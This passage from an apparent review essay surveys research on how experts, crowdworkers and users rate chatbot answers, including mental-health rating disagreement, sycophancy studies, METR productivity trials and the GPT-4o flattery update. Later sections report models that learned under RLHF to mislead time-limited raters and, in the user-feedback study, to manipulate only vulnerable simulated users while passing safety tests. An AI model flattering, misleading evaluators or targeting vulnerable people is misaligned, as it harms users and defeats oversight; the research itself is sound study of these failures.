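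The experts differed most on boundaries. C gave a high score only if the response reminded the user that it came from an AI system and not a professional. Few responses did, so C gave 332 of the 360 a score of 2. A thought it was enough for a response to suggest professional help and not claim to offer therapy. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that A scored 4. A developer who required a score of at least 3 would have accepted nearly every response using A's labels and rejected more than nine in ten using C's.

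Jafari and colleagues call this an irreducible conflict of values, but some of it looks like a fault in the rubric. A score of 4 required a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a recommendation to seek professional care when warranted. A score of 2 meant the response had no disclaimer and strayed into diagnosis or treatment plans. A response that sent the user to a doctor without mentioning AI fitted neither description, so A and C had to decide which part mattered more. If the form had asked about the disclaimer and the referral separately, they would probably have agreed on both answers. They would still have disagreed about whether the disclaimer is necessary, but the developer could have seen that this was the dispute.

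The statistics also make the psychiatrists seem more directly opposed than they were. Ratings of boundaries had a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.20, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Jafari and colleagues interpret this as showing that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others systematically scored low. However, if A gave every response a 4 and C gave every response a 2, alpha would be about −1, even though they never ranked two responses in opposite orders. The ICC used in the study also counts a difference in strictness as disagreement. Strictness matters much less in pairwise comparisons, so the low figures are a clear warning to developers who collect scores, but a less clear one to those who collect comparisons.

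The scores for harm are particularly hard to interpret. According to the paper, C's high scores suggest that C thought the responses more dangerous than the others did, but a 5 on its rubric means no foreseeable harm. If C followed the rubric, C thought the responses safer than the others did, but less adequate in other ways.

The study had only one psychiatrist for each outlook, so it also can't separate the effect of the outlook from that of the individual psychiatrist. Jafari and colleagues present their result as proof that experts can disagree this much, and want other panels to repeat the test before anyone draws broader conclusions.

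### Clinicians who mostly agreed

Clinicians at Spring Health, a mental health company, agreed far more often on what sounds like a similar task. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) studied VERA-MH, a safety test in which one AI model plays a user who may be at risk of suicide and an AI judge rates how a chatbot handles the conversation. To check the judge, six clinicians rated 90 of these conversations, three to each conversation. They considered whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk, asked about them, guided the user to human help, was supportive, and respected the limits of AI. They rated each of these five dimensions as best practice, suboptimal, high potential for harm, or not relevant.

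Their alpha was 0.77. The formula is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where *D*<sub>o</sub> is how often two raters differ on the same item and *D*<sub>e</sub> is how often two ratings drawn at random from the whole set would differ. Two clinicians differed in 229 of 1,350 comparisons, or 16.96%. Given how often they used each rating, random draws would have differed about 72.2% of the time, and 1 − 0.1696 / 0.722 is 0.77.

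| | The three psychiatrists | The VERA-MH clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Different outlooks and specialties | Six staff of one company |
| Material | 360 single responses | 90 conversations of up to 20 turns |
| Task | Score eight qualities from 1 to 5 | Complete 30 specific items that determine five ratings |
| Preparation | One 90-minute session | Training, then feedback after each set of 30 conversations |
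| Overall alpha | 0.15 | 0.77 |

Both papers report alpha, so the choice of statistic explains little of the gap. Bentley and colleagues counted all mismatches equally in their main figure, but they got a similar result when they took the size of each mismatch into account.

The range of material probably explains some of the difference. The clinicians rated 31% of items best practice, 34% suboptimal and 24% potentially very harmful, so there were large differences for them to agree on. The psychiatrists gave most responses high marks for safety, which left little real variation to measure. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), a political science study, shows how large this effect can be. Three PhD students agreed on 88% of labels for whether a text concerned fiscal policy, with an alpha of 0.73. They agreed on 90% of labels for commercial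 issues, but alpha was only 0.37 because few of the texts concerned that topic.

The clinicians may also have had an easier task because they read whole conversations. They could see whether the chatbot followed up on a worrying remark, whereas the psychiatrists saw only a single reply and had to guess what would happen next.

The rubric probably made the biggest difference. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) describe it in *VERA-MH* as a sequence of up to 35 questions, mostly yes-or-no, that starts with the most serious faults. The first answer that reveals a fault sets the rating for that dimension. They report that this structure made clinicians more consistent with one another. For example, a clinician can check whether a chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts by looking for the question in the transcript.

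The rubric also settles some of the questions that divided the psychiatrists. It rates a chatbot as suboptimal if it never tells or reminds the user that it is an AI. Experts A and C would both have had to apply that rule, whether or not they agreed with it. The rubric's authors had decided these questions before the clinicians started work, after consulting outside clinicians, AI developers and people who had experienced suicidal thoughts. In Coyne's terms, the clinicians were mostly extending the authors' judgement. Their high agreement shows that the rules are clear enough to apply, but not that clinicians in general would have written the same rules.

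The rules did not remove every serious dispute either. When the clinicians' ratings differed, the most common split, in 27.5% of cases, was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". One serious fault is enough for the worst rating, so two clinicians who differ on a single item can end up at opposite extremes. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and they also say the clinicians may have agreed more because they worked for the same company. The authors all work for Spring Health and own shares in it, so a test with outside clinicians would be more convincing.

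### Which questions experts answer alike

In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), the same three experts answered 21 questions, which makes it easier to see how the question affects agreement. The questions came from four schemes for rating empathy, each with its own dataset. The experts applied them to 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. The median kappa, weighted to penalise large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.58.

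The experts agreed well on how much practical advice a reply contained (0.77) and whether it explored the other person's feelings and experiences (0.76), but poorly on whether it communicated an understanding of those experiences (0.29). An expert can point to advice or a follow-up question in a reply, but must partly guess whether the reply shows understanding.

Asking experts more questions doesn't necessarily produce more information. One scheme asked separately whether a reply would make someone feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen, and the experts' answers to these questions overlapped heavily. The three psychiatrists' scores for the severity and likelihood of harm were also closely correlated (0.91). In both cases, the separate scores may reflect little more than one general impression.

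Kumar and colleagues also compared the experts with crowdworkers and AI judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to agree with the experts on the questions where the experts agreed with one another, with a correlation of 0.67 across questions. The correlation for crowdworkers was only 0.17. A developer therefore can't assume that contractors will match the experts on a question just because the experts agree on it.

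Clearer instructions can raise agreement even when the concept is difficult. The three PhD students who wrote the political science study and labelled its texts first reached an alpha of 0.27 on whether a text discussed an adversary's domestic politics. They then wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, relabelled the same texts and reached 0.64. Some of that gain may have come from having seen the texts before and written the rules themselves. But most of the recent AI models also came closer to the students' labels under the new instructions, and the models couldn't have benefited from practice in the same way.

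The researchers also examined whether experts would have done better than the students. For three of the 14 tasks, they had labels from the people who coded the texts for the original research, and the students disagreed with those coders no more than with each other. They then recruited five political scientists with relevant expertise, two for texts on climate security and three for texts on fiscal policy. Each labelled 20 texts, ten on which 13 AI models had mostly agreed and ten on which the models were most divided. The experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on the texts where the models mostly agreed and 60% of the time, not much better than chance, on the others.

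These percentages are rough because they come from only 20 easy and 20 divisive texts. They also don't show that PhD students can replace experts generally. Everyone applied the same written definitions, which left less room for specialist knowledge than a question about warfarin would. Nakamura and colleagues do show that expertise may not settle a dispute when the text or the instructions are ambiguous. They suggest using disagreement between AI models to find such texts, so that people can review them and improve the instructions. This works well for finding texts that divide people, but it won't find errors that the models and the people share.

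### Experts who change their minds

Experts can't be expected to agree reliably with one another if their own scores change when they rate the same item again. Jafari and colleagues couldn't measure this because their three psychiatrists scored each response only once. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, asked experts in language technology and IT to rescore some business proposals about three months later. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 25% fell by one point and 37.5% rose by one point. The paper doesn't report how many scores this covers, and the percentages are consistent with as few as eight. Still, the result is a reason to have experts repeat some ratings before treating every disagreement as a matter of principle. Such inconsistency is unlikely to explain Expert C's 332 scores of 2, but it could explain many of the one-point gaps on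 other factors.

Lin and colleagues also found that experts' descriptions of their standards did little to help predict their scores. They adjusted a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to imitate each of nine experts. Adding an expert's stated criteria to information about their background made the model match the expert's scores less often for seven experts and more often for only one. The model may have been too weak to use the criteria, or the experts may have relied on knowledge that they couldn't put into words. The criteria may also have been partly rationalisations, since the experts wrote them after scoring. The explanations that psychiatrists gave in interviews could be too, because the interviews also came after the ratings. C's account of boundaries is more credible than most because it fits C's scores so closely.

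### What agreement can and cannot show

When an item has one correct label, agreement limits how accurate experts can be. Suppose there are two possible labels and two experts agree on 60% of items. On each of the other 40%, one of them must be wrong, so their average accuracy can't exceed 80%. If they agree on 93%, their average accuracy could be as high as 96.5%, but it could also be as low as 3.5%, since they might both be wrong whenever they agree.

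Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the AI judges in VERA-MH, rated the same conversations five times with nearly identical results (alpha of 0.97). Yet it identified only 77% of the cases that the clinicians as a group rated potentially very harmful, so it presumably missed many of the same cases every time.

Two experts can also disagree when neither is careless or mistaken. Expert B pointed out that two psychiatrists who read the same reply may imagine different patients, and the reply may suit one patient and harm the other. Giving both psychiatrists the same information about the user could resolve that disagreement. Expert A noted that a reassuring reply might feel supportive now but delay treatment for years. Researchers could investigate this by following users over time. Neither the shared information nor the follow-up would fully settle how much inconvenience or distress a chatbot should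 cause some users to protect others.

More discussion between the experts might produce agreement on such questions, but Jafari and colleagues doubt that the agreement would be worth much. Experts who talk for long enough may just conform, and if they are asked to settle on a single answer, at least one may have to give up a reasonable view. A developer can check for this by recording each expert's labels before and after discussion. The discussion probably helped if an expert changed her label because a colleague pointed out a missed warning, but the original disagreement still matters if she changed it only because she was outnumbered.

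### Keeping the disagreement or choosing a side

Most developers would average the psychiatrists' scores. Suppose A and B give a response 4 for boundaries and C gives it 2 because it has no disclaimer. The average is 3.3, so the response passes if the pass mark is 3. The developer has then rejected C's requirement for a disclaimer without deciding whether it was right.

Developers can instead keep each expert's label. Jafari and colleagues suggest that experts state their outlook before they start, so that the dataset records who objected and what view of care they held. The developer can then train a model to predict the different views separately, as in jury learning, or send contested responses for further review.

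For grading, Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range. Suppose experts agree that 60 of 100 responses are acceptable and ten are not, and have defensible reasons to disagree about the other 30. The share of acceptable responses is then between 60% and 90%, depending on how one decides the contested cases. The range reflects the disagreement accurately, but it can be too wide to be useful. If a rival model's range is 70% to 85%, the developer can't tell which model is better without deciding the contested cases.

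Keeping the spread of expert ratings also costs more. A developer needs several experts from each school to distinguish the school's view from one person's habits, and some repeated ratings to find out which experts are inconsistent. Three experts from each of three schools would mean paying for nine labels per response. Even then, the chatbot has to give the user one reply. It could take the most cautious option whenever experts disagree, but that still means choosing one view over the others, and it may end a supportive conversation with someone who has no other help.

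The other option is to choose one school of thought openly and hire experts who can apply its standards. This makes labels cheaper and more consistent, and outsiders can see the developer's choice and object to it. It works best when the developer knows who will use the system. A crisis line, for instance, can reasonably favour clinicians who put immediate safety first. A general chatbot may be talking to someone in danger or to someone curious about coping strategies, and the same standard may not suit both.

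Choosing experts from one school of thought also raises agreement by leaving out the people most likely to object, so their agreement is no evidence that the school is right. Strict rules about boundaries may discourage people from relying too much on a chatbot, but they may also drive away users who can't afford a therapist. Psychiatrists can help estimate how many people each rule would harm, but concluding that they should therefore decide who bears the risk would be what Estlund calls the expert/boss fallacy.

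## Experiments that check preferences against facts and outcomes

Experts can agree and still be wrong, so some researchers check people's judgements against known answers, or measure what happened to people who relied on a response. These methods limit what they can study, because it is easier to check whether a program runs or a claim is true than whether a reply was kind.

### Confident wording and missed errors

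Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, examined how far overall scores reflect factual errors. They collected 900 texts, mostly AI-written news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowdworkers scored each text from 1 to 5 by their own standards. Another group checked each text for ten kinds of error, such as refusing a reasonable request, repeating itself or getting a fact wrong. Refusals lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. The scorers may have missed the factual errors, or noticed them and not cared much.

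A second experiment tested whether people notice mistakes. The researchers gave the models hidden instructions to answer either with authority or as if unsure of the subject. Since this might change how many mistakes the models made, the researchers checked 300 responses themselves for each kind of error. The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and they missed more of them when the wording was assertive. They also thought the cautious responses contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious responses were shorter and made fewer claims.

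The only answers to check against here are the researchers' own labels, which they call useful but not strictly unbiased, and they knew what they expected to find. The models also date from 2023. But Chi and colleagues found a similar pattern with a 2026 model, where lay raters often missed endorsement even with a list of behaviours to look for. Asking people about a specific fault therefore doesn't guarantee that they will see it.

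Hosking and colleagues found another problem with specific questions when they included, as an attention check, some responses that answered a different prompt. Crowdworkers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, although their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the prompt. A bad general impression seems to have affected their answers to every question on the form. This supports Coyne's suggestion to use separate raters for each dimension of quality, since someone who scores both accuracy and warmth may let one affect the other.

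### Agreeable answers against true ones

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked whether preference labels encourage sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy. They began with the labels that Anthropic's crowdworkers had produced in 2022. GPT-4 compared the responses in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then modelled the crowdworkers' choices as

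$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

where *φ*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if response *A* has more of feature *i*, −1 if *B* has more and 0 if they are equal, and *α*<sub>i</sub> is the weight that the crowdworkers seem to give the feature. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which response won. However, no feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points, so agreement alone would let a response beat an otherwise equal rival at most about 56% of the time. Truthfulness also helped.

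This analysis doesn't separate flattery from deserved agreement. If a user says something true, the better response will usually agree with it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) accounts for whether the user's claim was valid, using the Anthropic data, Chatbot Arena votes and the Community Alignment dataset. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, the difference varied between datasets, and it was often largest where agreement was appropriate. Preference labels therefore don't reward flattery everywhere, though they may for some subjects and kinds of user.

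Sharma and colleagues also tested preferences in cases where the correct answer was known. They collected 266 misconceptions and imagined a user stating each one. For each misconception, five crowdworkers compared a response that convincingly agreed with the user with one that corrected the user and explained the mistake. The crowdworkers could not use the internet or check facts in other ways. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. The agreeing responses were unusually persuasive because the researchers had generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one a reward model scored highest.

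The crowdworkers hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves, so they had less reason than a real user to want them confirmed. Sharma and colleagues expected this to make the crowdworkers' labels more reliable. That seems likely, but the experiment had no comparison group of people who believed the misconceptions.

The reward model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained partly on human labels, scored a response that agreed with the user's misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing response, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the falsehood higher 45% of the time. Developers may therefore be able to get some true answers scored above false ones by including explanations.

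Sharma and colleagues tested how such errors affect a chatbot's answers. They instructed a model to flatter the user, generated 4,096 responses to each misconception, and used the reward model to pick the best one. On the hardest misconceptions, the response it picked endorsed the falsehood about 75% of the time. A selector that always preferred truthful responses would have cut this to about 25%, so the reward model's mistaken preferences accounted for about 50 percentage points.

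### Raters with three or ten minutes

The crowdworkers in these experiments judged finished models, but during ordinary training a model adapts to what its raters approve of, which could make its errors harder to catch. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this by having people judge answers from the same models before and after training, without telling them which version they were reading.

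In one task, the model chose between two possible answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 raters through Upwork, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students, and gave them three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which would take about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so the raters had to skim. In the other task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering who knew Python well had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run it and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

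Wen and colleagues trained two reading models, one with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes and the other with a reward model based on earlier raters' verdicts on the same kind of argument. They had no comparable verdicts on programs, so they rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests of each program. A pilot study had shown that raters also relied mostly on simple tests.

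| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only the questions the model got wrong both before and after training. The models' accuracy barely changed, so a developer who looked only at approval would have wrongly reported an improvement.

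In the second row, the raters were less accurate than a coin toss, so a majority vote among them could have made the labels worse.

Carelessness doesn't explain the result, since the reading group used the full three minutes for both versions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds against 540). The effect also wasn't limited to a few gullible people, because 71% to 90% of raters got worse, depending on the setup. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being right instead of for gaining approval, the models became more accurate and misled people far less when they were wrong. This suggests that the problem is mainly what the developer rewards.

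The programming task also tests people with relevant skills, which few of the comparisons between experts and lay raters do. The students could read and run code, yet they approved nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs. Their verdicts correlated more strongly with one another (0.63) than with the truth (0.49). However, they had only ten minutes, and professional engineers with an afternoon might have done better. Wen and colleagues didn't compare raters of different ability, so skill may have helped a good deal even though it wasn't enough.

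The exact rates probably don't apply to today's chatbots. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and DeepSeek Coder, which were small even in 2024. A stronger model should make fewer mistakes on these tasks, but the remaining mistakes could be easier or harder to spot.

### People who asked about their own quarrels

A response can contain no false statements and still be bad for the person who prefers it. A man whose sister missed his birthday may enjoy hearing that she is selfish, and then lose the chance to make peace with her. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments on such conflicts with 1,604 people. The version that *Science* published under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 people.

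In two of the three experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged the person to be in the wrong. Each participant read one reply, which either endorsed the person's behaviour or sided with the forum. In the other experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had set up either to endorse their behaviour or to disapprove of it.

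The table shows how much higher or lower the participants who received endorsement scored on scales from 1 to 7.

| | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated source varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
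| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People thus gave higher ratings to the replies that left them less willing to apologise or try to put things right. In their messages to the other person, half of those who had received endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others.

The effect on ratings was modest in the live chat. Judging by the reported confidence interval, a randomly chosen rating from the endorsed group would be higher than one from the other group about 59% of the time. But a reward model can learn from a small, consistent difference if it has enough data, and this difference would favour endorsement in nearly every such conversation. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much.

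Giving the chatbot a more neutral tone probably wouldn't solve the problem. Cheng and colleagues wrote the replies in both a warm, human style and a neutral, machine-like one, and the style had no significant effect on how right people felt or whether they would make amends. Telling participants that a person or an AI system had written the reply didn't affect these judgements either, although they gave higher ratings when they thought it was a person. Many described the endorsing chatbot as "objective" or "fair", so they apparently didn't realise that they were rewarding flattery.

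It is less clear how much harm the endorsement did. No group received a neutral reply, partly because people in earlier tests often took neutral replies as approval. The results therefore can't show whether endorsement made people more stubborn or criticism made them more contrite. The ratings are ambiguous in the same way, since participants may have rewarded praise, punished blame, or both.

The standard for a correct answer is also weaker than in the programming task. A Reddit forum that had heard only one side judged the imagined conflicts. Nobody judged the real ones, and some of those participants may have been right to refuse an apology. The researchers also measured intentions straight after the conversation, so nobody knows who later apologised or whether they were glad they did. The experiments still establish that users' ratings and their willingness to repair a relationship can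 move in opposite directions, even when the quarrel is their own and they know more about it than any outside rater could.

### Programmers who were slower than they thought

Researchers can compare programmers' opinions of a tool with how long they take to complete tasks. In *The RealHumanEval* (2024), 243 programmers solved coding tasks with help from models that ranged from CodeLlama-7b to the much stronger GPT-4o. Some could ask a chatbot questions, and others received suggestions as they typed. The programmers' preferences didn't correlate with their performance, so a developer who chose a model by its popularity would not reliably have chosen the one that helped most. However, the study covered only a handful of models, which makes a weak relationship hard to detect.

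Comparing models with one another also doesn't show whether any of them was worth using. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, addressed this with a randomised trial. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers to complete 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

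Before they started, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After months of experience, they still estimated that it had cut their time by 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI than they would have without it.

The programmers in this trial were experts judging their own finished work in code they knew well, so the trial is the clearest warning here against assuming that experts are right. But they were estimating how long a task would have taken without AI, and nobody had done the same task both ways for them to compare. Their training prepares them for a different kind of judgement, such as whether code is correct. A programmer might also prefer AI because it makes the work less tiring, which is a real benefit even if it saves no time.

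The slowdown may be out of date. In a February update, METR (2026) described a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks by 57 programmers. For the ten who had taken part in the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the new recruits, the estimate was 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

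METR considers these figures unreliable, and probably too low, because people who expected the most from AI often stayed out. Some programmers preferred working with AI so strongly that they refused to take part if they had to do half their work without it, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some programmers worked on something else while an AI agent ran, which made their time hard to record. METR thinks AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but can't say by how much.

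Programmers may still know which tasks AI helps with, even if they misjudge how much. The blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed METR's later data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a 6% speedup overall, but 12% on tasks that programmers had predicted AI would shorten substantially. They made those predictions before learning whether they could use AI. This is a single informal analysis of data with serious gaps. If the result holds up, it would be a reason to trust programmers more when they compare two tasks or tools than when they estimate the size of one's benefit. It would also be a reason for developers to collect comparisons rather than scores.

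People's estimates of the benefit have meanwhile grown. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, and their median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. The two can differ for good reasons. If a researcher uses AI to build a chart in an hour instead of a week, but nobody much needed the chart, speed rises far more than value.

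METR doubts some of the answers. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could check the public output of two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. They may have learned from the earlier trial to distrust their impressions, they may have overcorrected, or their work may suit AI less well.

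### What time, tools and hindsight change

Contractors and crowdworkers are prone to miss false statements that come with confidence, agreement or a plausible argument. More time should help. Panels of three to five people with no time limit produced the answer key for Wen's reading task, so careful readers can evidently find the right answers if they have long enough. But the effect on training is less certain. The reading model that misled raters most had learned from verdicts given without a time limit, while the Chatbot Arena votes came from members of the public who could vote as fast as they liked. Slower labelling didn't prevent the problem in that reading model, perhaps because the reward model introduced errors of its own.

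Tools help if the rater knows what to check. Sharma's crowdworkers might have caught more misconceptions with a search engine, because a stated misconception is easy to look up. Wen's programmers could run the code, but a program can pass every test a rater thinks of and still fail on an unusual input. Similarly, in the ibuprofen case, a drug reference would give the contractor the same information a pharmacist has, if he thought to check for an interaction with warfarin.

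Users are more likely to lack an outside view of their situation than information about it. Cheng and colleagues found that replies endorsing the user's actions were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's perspective. A user who has just read such a reply has little basis for questioning it. An outside rater could notice the omission. The user could also notice it after talking to the other person, which is a reason to ask the user for a second rating some weeks later.

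Hindsight corrects a rating only if the user can see the outcome and connects it with the advice. With a credence quality, the outcome often isn't visible. Suppose one in 50 women who take ibuprofen with warfarin for a few days bleeds badly enough to notice. If 1,000 women follow the friendly but wrong answer and rate it a week later, 980 have no reason to change their minds, and some of the other 20 may blame something else, so the average rating would hardly move. A comparison with 1,000 women who received the correct answer could reveal the extra 20 cases, but nobody could ethically give out the wrong answer to run that experiment.

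METR's programmers had the same difficulty with a far more visible outcome. They knew when they finished each task, but not when they would have finished it otherwise. Only random assignment made that comparison possible, and only for the group as a whole, not for any one programmer's task. Where developers can measure an outcome that matters, such as time spent or errors found later, they can use random assignment to check every group's preferences, including the experts'. They can also show raters the results, as METR's staff had seen theirs, and test whether their next judgements improve.

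## What deployed systems show about users' ratings and public votes

People who use a live chatbot ask their own questions and are affected by the answers, unlike most of the raters in the experiments. Developers collect their judgements mainly through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer and through public votes on sites such as Arena, where visitors compare two models. Both methods supply more labels than any experiment can, but they record little beyond the rating or vote itself.

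### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces part of the problem to users' ratings.

OpenAI trains its chatbots on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For this update, it added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and fresh data. Each change had looked like an improvement when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes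 favour agreeable answers.

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests, which generally looked good, and gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Experienced model designers on its staff also talked to the model in sessions that OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, but some testers said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy that could have settled the matter, and the company released the model on the basis of the good results, despite the concerns of a few staff.

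OpenAI began the release on a Thursday. By Sunday it had recognized a problem with the model's behavior, so it changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

OpenAI concluded that it had made the wrong call and that it was responsible for interpreting users' feedback correctly. It promised to block future releases over behaviour problems even if the user trials looked good and the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also added tests for sycophancy. It still wanted users to judge its models, but to get more from them than clicks, it said it would sometimes invite them to try a model early and comment on it directly.

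This is weaker evidence for experts over users than it might seem. The testers knew OpenAI's written standards well and judged whether the model met them, which Coyne calls extension. They were not psychologists or counsellors, and they sensed a problem without identifying it. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If they felt that way about every third update, their unease would be a poor reason to stop one. User feedback was also among the signals OpenAI was watching the weekend it recognised the problem.

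OpenAI's explanation of the cause is also tentative. The company calls it an early assessment and gives no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy those ratings caused.

### Who rates an answer, and when

Most people who get an answer from a chatbot don't rate it. Even on Arena, a site built around voting, visitors had cast about 82 million votes in more than 700 million conversations by June 2026, according to Arena. That is one vote for every eight or nine conversations, though some parts of the site don't offer a vote. People who use ChatGPT to get something done presumably rate a much smaller share of their conversations.

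Strong feelings probably make people more likely to rate an answer, so the few who do may not be typical. If they were typical, the small sample would do little harm. Suppose 1,000 people receive a frank answer about their business plan and another 1,000 receive a flattering one. The frank answer satisfies more people, but few of them say so, while those it annoys are quick to complain. The flattering answer delights some people and leaves others with a vague doubt that few report.

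| | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied readers | 700 | 600 |
| Thumbs up | 7 (1% of the satisfied) | 18 (3% of the satisfied) |
| Thumbs down | 12 (4% of the dissatisfied) | 4 (1% of the dissatisfied) |
| Positive share of ratings | 37% | 82% |

These numbers are invented, but they show how ratings can reverse the order of two answers even if every click is sincere. Collecting ten times as many ratings would give the same percentages. To correct them, the developer would need to know how satisfied the users who gave no rating were. It could ask a random sample of users for a rating, which would help as long as most of them agreed to give one.

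Thumbs ratings also lack a comparison, because the user has seen only one answer and doesn't know what a better one would have looked like. If people who ask for jokes are in a better mood than people who ask about tax, the model will get more praise for its jokes, whatever their quality. Pairwise votes avoid this problem because the same person compares two responses to the same prompt.

Timing is a separate problem. The founder with the flattering answer may rate it before showing the plan to anyone who might invest.

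Thumbs-down ratings are probably more useful than thumbs-up ones. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A user is well placed to notice that the chatbot misunderstood the question or ignored an instruction, and a developer can send those conversations to someone who can identify the fault. When the woman gives the warm answer about ibuprofen a thumbs-up, the developer learns only that she liked it.

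### Training on ratings from simulated users

User ratings appeal to developers because they are free and keep arriving, and because satisfied users are good for business. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what could happen if a developer trained a model directly on these ratings. AI models simulated users who discussed personal problems, asked for help with bookings, wanted advice about risky choices or raised political questions. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings it had received.

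The model had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all the settings. Within a few rounds, it learned to deceive or manipulate the simulated users wherever this earned better ratings.

In those runs, every simulated user could be won over by harmful replies. The researchers then made most users in the personal-problem setting immune, so that they disapproved of harmful replies. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to identify them and behave badly only with them. A developer would struggle to spot this, because a random sample of 50 conversations would have a 36% chance of including no vulnerable users. Staff who talked to the model as themselves might never see the behaviour.

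Mixing ordinary safety training into the process reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could falsely reassure developers. Using AI judges to remove bad conversations from the training data helped more, but the model was sometimes still manipulative in subtler ways. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

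The 2% result depends on how the researchers designed their simulated users. They gave the vulnerable ones a background, visible to the model, suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Real users don't come with such a description, though a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations might infer one. OpenAI found cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it generally does. Williams and colleagues accept that their simulated ratings aren't representative of real ones in every setting, but argue that a small minority of users who rate this way is enough to cause problems. Their experiments support this possibility but can't show how often it happens in real products.

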